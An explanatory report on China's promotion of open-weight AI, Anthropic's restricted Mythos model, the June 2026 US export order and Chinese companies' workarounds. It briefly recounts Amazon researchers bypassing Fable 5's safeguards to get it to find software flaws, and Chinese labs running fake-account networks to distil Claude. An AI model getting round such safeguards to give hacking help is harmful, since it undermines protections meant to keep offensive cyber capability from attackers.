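# China's support for open AI and its fear of Anthropic's closed Mythos model, August 2026

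## What was reported in August 2026

China's government promotes artificial intelligence that anyone can download, run and alter, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish such models. In early August 2026, news outlets reported that officials in Beijing feared Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability that the American company Anthropic offers only to organisations it selects, which include no Chinese companies.

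In *China champions open AI to the world*, published on 4 August, the technology news site The Next Web wrote that China had spent a year telling the world that AI should be "open, cheap and shared", while its officials were privately "unnerved by one American model that is none of those things". The article drew on a Bloomberg report of the same day. President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States on 24 September for a summit with President Donald Trump, and talks on AI were expected before then.

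### Open models, closed models and Mythos

An AI model's behaviour is determined by a very large set of learned numbers called weights. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, or often, loosely, open source. An accounting firm with enough computing power can download one of DeepSeek's models, run it on its own server, and keep using it whatever DeepSeek later decides. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Someone who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude to tidy up a job application sends the text to a service that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic can turn the customer away, block a whole country, or end the service.

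Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access so they can find and repair flaws in their software. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the eleven outside launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later added more organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people.

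In June Anthropic released two more models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was restricted like its predecessor. Fable 5 belongs to the same class, but Anthropic sells it for general use with added safeguards. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme that had three tiers of access for security professionals and by then included Mythos 5.1.

### What Bloomberg reported and what The Next Web added

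Bloomberg attributed its central claims to people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive. According to the opening of the report, which also appears in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, officials in Beijing were worried about the hacking ability of Mythos and of "other artificial intelligence frontier models" from American companies. Frontier models are the most capable of their day. Bloomberg's sources said the officials saw such models as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes.

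That is thin sourcing for a claim about what a government fears. Bloomberg named no Chinese official and did not say how many officials held the view, how senior they were or which ministries they worked for. The report is decent evidence that some people in Beijing are worried and want that known shortly before a summit, or at least don't mind it being known, but it is weaker evidence that the Chinese state has a settled position.

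The only named Chinese commentator is Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai. His remarks appear in a Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report, InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). Wu tied the concern about Anthropic to a broader one about American AI companies, which can collect their customers' data and share it with the US government or military. He called the worry understandable, but it differs from the headline's concern about Mythos. China could address the data problem by keeping American AI services off Chinese networks, but that would do little against an attacker abroad who used Mythos to break into Chinese systems.

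The Next Web narrowed the story from Bloomberg's "Mythos and other" American models to a single American model, the one that China "fears most". Bloomberg's account does not rank the models by how much anyone fears them. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also narrowed the phrase, summarising the concern as being about Mythos and other models made by Anthropic, which leaves out every other American developer. The Next Web changed the tone as well, writing that officials "resent" the refusal of access, where Bloomberg wrote that they "question" it.

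The irony is also The Next Web's own interpretation. Bloomberg reported both China's support for open AI and its fear of Mythos, but did not call them inconsistent. In the passage that InternetUA carries towards the end, Bloomberg noted as background that open-weight models had let Beijing present itself abroad as a leader in spreading AI. Beijing had offered technology and training to developing countries and helped to launch a cooperation group with 29 members. The Next Web moved this background to the top and found the inconsistency "hard to miss". It may be right, but the claim needs an argument to support it, because none of Bloomberg's sources made the point.

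The Next Web left out two facts that matter more for that argument than what it included. Bloomberg had also reported that Chinese officials were uneasy about China's own models and had discussed with companies including Alibaba how to reduce the risks as those models grew more powerful. A week earlier, Yuyuantantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, had proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on how capable and risky each one was. Together, these facts suggest that the government is nervous about very capable models in general and is beginning to wonder whether all Chinese models should stay open.

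Chinese analysts had also been complaining in public about exclusion from Mythos since April, so "in private" needs some qualification. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions to the launch, includes a commentary by China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC. They wrote that Glasswing excluded Chinese security companies completely. They argued that Mythos had found serious flaws in open-source software and operating systems on which Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals also depend, and that Chinese firms would have to hunt for those flaws unaided. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described something close to this four months later. By the end of August, the evidence of displeasure was no longer limited to anonymous briefings. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) carried another Bloomberg story, dated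 31 August, on a Chinese rebuke of the company ahead of the AI talks.

### Did Washington cut off foreign access?

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for a time and then reached a settlement with the administration, as Bloomberg reported. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Five weeks later, The Next Web drew on the same Bloomberg article but described only the restriction, saying that Washington judged the risk from Mythos severe enough in June "to cut off foreign access entirely".

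The American government's ban applied to foreigners everywhere and covered a model on general sale as well as the restricted one. A reader of the August article would assume that the ban was still in force, and probably also that it was aimed at China.

### Is the model one that China "cannot legally touch"?

By August, the known obstacle to Chinese access to Mythos was Anthropic's own policy. The company had blocked its services to Chinese-controlled firms in 2025, citing US national security, according to InternetUA's translation of Bloomberg. Terms of service have legal force as a contract, so the word "legally" has some basis, but it suggests a statute or an export rule. Neither Bloomberg nor The Next Web cited one then in force that kept Mythos from China.

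Anthropic also decides which organisations may use Mythos, so in August most American companies could not use it either. Ordinary Claude is officially unavailable in China too, but ChinaTalk describes Chinese programmers using and discussing it freely, even though some people there call it "anti-China AI". Getting into a programme whose members Anthropic picks by name is much harder than getting round a regional block on a product that millions of people can buy.

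Because the bar is a company rule, Anthropic decides whether to change it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China and has called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. If the bar were American law, Beijing would have to take its complaint to Washington, and the summit would be the natural place to raise it.

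### Where the 83% came from

The Next Web wrote that "one GovTech assessment" had found that Mythos chained hundreds of vulnerabilities together and wrote working exploit code on its first attempt, and that this worked more than 83% of the time. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as taking control of a machine. Chaining means combining several flaws, each too weak to do the job alone.

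It is unclear what the GovTech assessment was. The name could refer to the American trade magazine Government Technology, which publishes at govtech.com. Its commentary *The Arrival of Mythos*, by Alan Shark of George Mason University, contains no such figure and no test; Shark relies on Anthropic's description of what the model can do. The magazine also ran a news story about an outside report on Mythos whose co-authors include Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The Next Web may have meant this, though nothing confirms it. Singapore also has a government agency called GovTech. A minister there, Tan (2026), in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference*, spoke of Mythos reportedly finding unknown flaws and chaining them into working exploits, which is close to The Next Web's wording. But Tan was passing on Anthropic's report,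 not presenting a Singaporean test.

The number almost certainly comes from the CyberGym benchmark, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in Anthropic's own run, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The score counts only one attempt at each task, which also fits The Next Web's "first attempt". At some point, the result was attributed to a different author and its meaning was changed.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source software projects. Google's automated testing service had found all of the flaws, and the projects had already repaired them. In the main version of the test, the AI system receives the program's code from before the repair and a written description of the flaw, which usually gives its type, cause and rough location. The system then has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers run that input on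 the old and repaired versions of the program, with monitoring tools that force a crash whenever the program misuses its memory. An attempt succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and the best AI systems in their own 2025 tests scored only around 20%. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 67%, so Mythos's 83% was a large advance. But that score is for reproducing flaws that someone else had found, described and fixed. It does not come from the benchmark's harder setting, in which the system gets the code and no description.

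A crash is also not the same as a working exploit. A proof of concept, the kind of input CyberGym requires, shows that a flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it, but not that the attacker could gain anything by doing so. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post about a newer benchmark called ExploitBench, makes the same distinction. ExploitBench divides building an exploit into five tiers, and reproducing the flaw is only the second, one step above getting the program to run the faulty code.

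Tests that did count working exploits gave lower figures. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes one in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with five tries at each. In 181 of the 250 trials (72.4%), the model produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code. When Anthropic had it work from recent security patches instead, it built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. Those results should worry anyone slow to install updates. They are also the ones that fit The Next Web's description, and none reaches 83%.

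The figure of "hundreds" of chained vulnerabilities looks like a mistake. Anthropic describes a browser exploit that chained four, and its launch announcement mentions "several" in the core of the Linux operating system. The larger number may come from the benchmark, where Mythos reproduced 83.1% of 1,507 flaws, or about 1,250, but it reproduced each one in a separate task.

### The two questions behind the contrast

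The contrast remains despite these errors. China promotes open models, some of its officials reportedly fear Mythos, and Anthropic refuses to supply it. A government might, without contradicting itself, back open models because they win it customers and influence abroad, and fear Mythos because of what an adversary could do with it. The Next Web instead treats the combination as an embarrassment for China, a champion of openness unnerved by a closed system.

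How much bargaining power Anthropic or Washington gains by refusing China access to Mythos depends on whether China can get by without the model, and on which of the two complaints Bloomberg's sources described matters more to Beijing. If Beijing wants to use Mythos for ordinary purposes, whoever controls access can offer it in return for a concession. If Beijing fears an American attack, access might help it find and repair its own security flaws, but the United States would still have the model to attack with.

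## How China is kept from Mythos

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies began seven months before Mythos and continued after the June export order, which lasted eighteen days. The US government has also had more say over who gets Mythos than Anthropic's published rules suggest.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's terms of service already excluded customers in China, but a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and open an account from there. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic tried to close that gap with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from excluded countries, wherever those organisations operate. Majority ownership is enough, whether direct or through other companies. If a Beijing company owns 80% of an Irish holding company that owns a software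 firm in Toronto, the Toronto firm can't use Claude.

RTÉ noted that OpenAI also kept ChatGPT out of China, but The Decoder called the ownership test the first policy of its kind from a major American AI company. The test also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Anthropic's main argument was that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. It also worried about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Neither reason depends on Mythos. Anthropic had published both reasons eleven months before Bloomberg reported Chinese officials' complaint about being refused access, and they applied to every product the company sold.

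### Choosing who gets Mythos

A company that passes the ownership test must still be chosen by Anthropic to join Project Glasswing, and by June 2026 the US government was checking those choices. Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations for government approval and then added 50 more without promptly telling officials, according to the Washington Post, as summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. While checking the additions, the White House reportedly found a South Korean telecoms company that it suspected of links with China.

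Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which drew on Wired's report, Anthropic revoked the carrier's access as soon as the White House asked, although nobody had yet threatened Anthropic with export controls.

SK Telecom's own business in China is tiny, with about $1.9 million of revenue in 2024 and seven employees. But its parent, SK Group, has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy, which apparently concerned the White House. It is unclear why the chipmaker SK hynix, which belongs to the same group, still received Mythos in the same expansion. SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China, but Tom's Hardware found that the carrier still lists an investment of roughly $17 million in a venture it formed with the state-owned China Unicom.

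If South Korea's largest carrier can lose access to Mythos because of its parent's investments, a Chinese bank has little chance of getting access, even if Anthropic wanted to grant it.

### The June export order

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter's licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied to any foreign country and any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the restriction covered even foreign nationals on its own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

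Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The department informs one company that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as fairly common in the chip trade, where Commerce uses them to stop sales to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter covered everyone in the world except US citizens and permanent residents.

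He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that Commerce administers under that act, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

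The order came closest to being about China in its use of Section 744.22, a rule meant to keep technology away from hostile military spies. The order applied the rule to every foreigner, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let a dentist in Canada write invoices with Fable. Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but it found no precedent for extending a rule about specific countries to all foreigners.

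The order also depended on a new idea, that remote use of a model counts as an export. Most people would call it an export if Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos to a laboratory in Shanghai, but when a customer abroad types a question into Fable, only the answer crosses the border. Commerce had consistently treated remote use as outside export law, so long as the customer received no source code or underlying technology. It had said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the department's website when Lutnick's order was in force. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote use under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

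The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out a better argument for the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He points out that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and that some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore count as a controlled export. On this theory Commerce could restrict dangerous answers. To restrict every answer, including harmless ones, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

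Anthropic switched off both models for everyone on the evening of 12 June, because the order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States too, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the wording about foreigners was a way to take the models off the market altogether, and The Next Web's description of the order as a cut-off of foreign access misses its purpose.

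Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the "trusted partners" on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Mythos may have returned first, despite being the more dangerous model, because it went only to organisations that officials had approved, while Fable's safety depended on its safeguards working with millions of strangers.

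On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order altogether. Reuters saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return: look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

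Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of the company's promises, including early government access to new models and their safeguards so that officials can test both before a broad release. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, though still not to China.

### Why Washington issued the order

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, so the explanations come from Anthropic, a presidential adviser's posts on X, and anonymous officials.

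The best-supported explanation for the controls involves Fable. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Amazon reported this to the administration. The adviser David Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. Anthropic says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the software flaws were minor and already known.

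In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had found a flaw and also written code to show how someone could exploit it. Anthropic later gave the same task to other models and found that every one it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass gave a hacker in China nothing that a Chinese company wasn't already supplying. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but about 100 cybersecurity professionals took a similar view in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models were good at this work but not "uniquely good".

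The two sides also disagreed about the fix. Anthropic trained another filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said the center and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it do more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail to block one technique.

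The other explanation is that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported this for Semafor the day after the order, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, and attributed it to one unnamed person. He wrote that it was unclear which organisation was involved, how it had got in, and how the White House had learned of it. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the Fable bypass and the export controls.

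Two weeks later Semafor summarised its scoop differently, writing that US officials had been concerned about Anthropic releasing Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms provider. So the "China-linked group" may have been SK Telecom. In that case Anthropic had given the model to a customer the White House considered unsuitable, and nobody had broken in. That would also fit Anthropic's denial, which covered only the talks about Fable and the controls. The White House had asked it to cut off SK Telecom some days earlier. But nobody has confirmed that the two stories are about the same organisation, and a separate intrusion remains possible. The claim that a Chinese group got hold of Mythos still rests on Semafor's single source.

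Both concerns probably contributed. The Washington Post's White House sources said the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, so it had started before Amazon's warning. But a worry about who had Mythos does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Fable, or why he released Fable only after Anthropic had changed its safeguards.

### Chinese companies use Claude anyway

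Anthropic's ban on ordinary Claude has large gaps. In early July the Financial Times reported that staff at large Chinese companies were using it through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. The 2025 rule was supposed to end this arrangement. Engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also found ways to use Claude. At the end of August, Bloomberg concluded in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle that the ban did not seem to have effectively stopped Chinese companies from using Anthropic's products.

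Anthropic's attempts to catch them have caused a row. Users discovered that Claude Code, its programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag people in China or with links to a Chinese AI lab. An Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, described this as an experiment from March to prevent account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code at work and told them to use Qoder, its in-house alternative, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

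In an article translated in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?*, a Chinese commentator predicted that all the mainstream Chinese technology companies would follow within days, but admitted that their programmers rarely used the in-house tools. So by July some of the pressure to stop using Claude was coming from Chinese employers, who had previously tolerated it or, in Ant's case, paid for it.

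These workarounds don't give access to Mythos 5, but they may well give access to Fable 5, which shares the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable through the same services that Ant's employees had been using, so Chinese engineers who could get into Claude Code in July could presumably get Fable as well, unless Anthropic caught them. They would then have had the model that China is officially shut out of, with filters that block hacking help. Those filters, which Amazon's researchers partly got round in June, are the main barrier between these users and Mythos's most dangerous abilities.

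### The distillation accusations

Anthropic's more serious complaint is that Chinese labs use Claude to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and its rivals routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects when a competitor distils Claude through fraudulent accounts and against the terms of service. It made its accusations in three rounds during 2026.

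| When | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 across the three labs |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| June | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September | Seven labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi | 151 million in one Alibaba operation | |

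The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which also describes how the campaigns worked. The labs bought access from resellers who ran large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts active at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The labs sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at particular skills, mainly coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning through long tasks, and collected the answers as training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

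Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter to two senators. Reuters saw the letter, and Euronext (2026) carried the Reuters report. The activity ran from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic argued that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarised the September figure, which is about five times as large as the June one. It is unclear whether the two figures overlap.

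Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment patterns and account data that in some cases matched the public profiles of individual staff. That is reasonable evidence of who sent the prompts, but much weaker evidence of how far the answers improved anyone's model, which is what matters for Mythos. DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs accused in February, accounted for only about 1% of that round's exchanges.

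American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of the same practice in an advisory on 8 September. But neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI industry owes to distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observed. The Alibaba operation in the September disclosure copied from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are both on general sale.

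Alibaba had not answered the June accusation by the end of August. The most developed Chinese reply came from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. His first point is correct, and Anthropic concedes it, but it doesn't address the fake accounts.

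Anthropic has asked the government for help because it has few legal tools of its own. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. This was the copying Anthropic most wanted to stop, but it remained only a breach of the company's terms of service, even though Commerce had stretched export law far enough to stop an ordinary Canadian from using Fable.

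### The barriers in December 2026

Anthropic's ownership rule still applies, and the company still decides who can use Mythos. The programme that replaced Glasswing in October is open to more security professionals, so there are more accounts that could be lent, sold or stolen. The export order is gone, though Lutnick kept the power to bring it back.

The US government kept informal influence over access to Mythos after the order ended. On 30 June, after the controls had been lifted, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign partners should get Mythos 5. A Chinese bank that wanted the model to check its own systems would need Anthropic to waive the ownership rule and then admit it to the programme. The White House could still object, and when it objected to SK Telecom, Anthropic gave way at once.

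## Why China promotes open AI, and whether its fear contradicts that

The Chinese government was encouraging open-source AI almost nine years before Anthropic announced Mythos. When President Xi Jinping endorsed it in July 2026, he used a phrase from the 2017 national AI plan, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The officials who drafted that plan used the phrase loosely, to mean that companies and researchers should share software and technical advances. They can't have been thinking about the weights of large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and DeepSeek, because the Google research paper that led to such models was only days old.

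### What Beijing advocates

Beijing tells other governments that AI should be shared. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for helping developing countries catch up in both AI and the ability to govern it. A later plan, published in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good".

China's plans for its own economy also support open AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan in August 2025, with targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, traces support for open development from the 2017 plan to AI+. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes another promise from AI+, to help the Global South (roughly,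 the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) strengthen its own AI.

Xi addressed both themes on 17 July 2026, when he spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) made four recommendations. The first was to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second was to keep AI "secure and controllable" and always under human control, using laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American restrictions. Towards the end he called for better measures to prevent loss of control.

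Chinese leaders have long insisted on having both development and security, and Webster argues that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance them for AI. He thinks some observers misread the line about open source as proof that China had committed itself to open-weight models whatever the risk. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But she had not previously seen Xi speak of loss of control over AI in particular. The Next Web's summary of China's message as "open, cheap and shared" left out the half about control.

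The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that will promote international cooperation and global governance. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela signed, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University (2026) lists seven more that signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026).

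Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of this obliges a Chinese company to publish a model, but Cheung and Wang see access to models as WAICO's main offer. They compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to provide development finance, except that China has already supplied the models. Because anyone can download them, a country gets no extra access by joining WAICO.

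Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most, because developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules made by others. But she wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes it's working.

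### Openness as an instrument

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate that training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million. Anyone can then download the model for free. One explanation for Beijing's support is that China gains more from this than it gives away. If so, Beijing never supported openness on principle, and Chinese officials can fear an American model without contradicting that support.

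Openness helps China make up for a shortage of computing power. According to minutes leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that this shortage explained all the differences between Chinese and American AI, including those in talent. DeepSeek hadn't confirmed the minutes when National Business Daily published its account, but one of the company's institutional investors told the newspaper they were genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

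The figure most often quoted from the minutes is 5%, but reports differ on what it measures. Cheung and Wang report Liang as saying that China has only 5% of America's computing power, which puts it two years behind. Zhang's article for the business news service Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports a narrower claim, that DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of the leading American companies with about 5% of their computing power, and was 12 to 18 months behind them. The narrower claim is safer to rely on because Liang knows what hardware his own company has. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

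Spending estimates also show a large gap between the countries, though they don't support a number as exact as 5%. Luong cites estimates that four American technology giants invested at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate put the Chinese total as high as $98 billion.

Open weights let Chinese labs build on each other's work. For example, DeepSeek made one of its smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen instead of training one from scratch. Developers abroad also adapt and improve Chinese models at their own expense. American companies that keep their weights secret have to repeat much of one another's work.

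Many people also say that Chinese labs publish their weights because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. A company in Jakarta that runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines, for example, uses none of DeepSeek's computing power. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that China has underused data centres, and that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese company, is also the most prolific publisher of open weights. If a chip shortage were the reason, Alibaba would have the least need to publish its models.

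The Alibaba example is hard to dismiss. The idle data centres are weaker evidence, since they may not have the chips that a particular start-up needs. Webster still thinks limited access to chips makes it hard for start-ups to serve users while training their next models. But Liang doesn't seem to be trying to turn customers away. He told investors that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. Other companies can download the weights and sell the same service, but they can't run the model as cheaply, so they make no money at that price. He said others would undercut DeepSeek if it wanted a hundredfold profit instead of a sixfold one.

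Chinese chipmakers also benefit from open models. Part of Nvidia's strength is CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on its chips. A Chinese rival has to show that popular models run well on its own hardware, and Cheung and Wang point out that chipmakers can adapt to a model directly once its weights are public. Liang claimed that Chinese products were quickly breaking CUDA's hold, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and production is limited. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also said that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic supplier and could get "some noncompliant chips" elsewhere. DeepSeek and Huawei work together directly, so they could adapt DeepSeek's models to Huawei's chips without publishing anything. Public weights probably matter more to smaller chipmakers without such a partner.

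The US government also finds published weights hard to block. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, noticed the gap and wrote in June 2026 that Chinese models could spread worldwide and that American regulators would struggle to stop them. A month later, people in Washington were discussing whether to ban open-weight models by country of origin.

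Zhang Huibin also argues that countries that adopt free Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. This may be too optimistic, because an engineer in Nairobi who downloads Alibaba's Qwen can retrain it and ignore the norms Alibaba intended. Schaefer sees a more practical benefit, a chance for China to make other countries dependent on the rest of its technology. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models create demand for computing, which Alibaba's cloud business sells. That business grew by 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter.

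The adoption figures are impressive, though they measure different things. Most come from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models.

| Date | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
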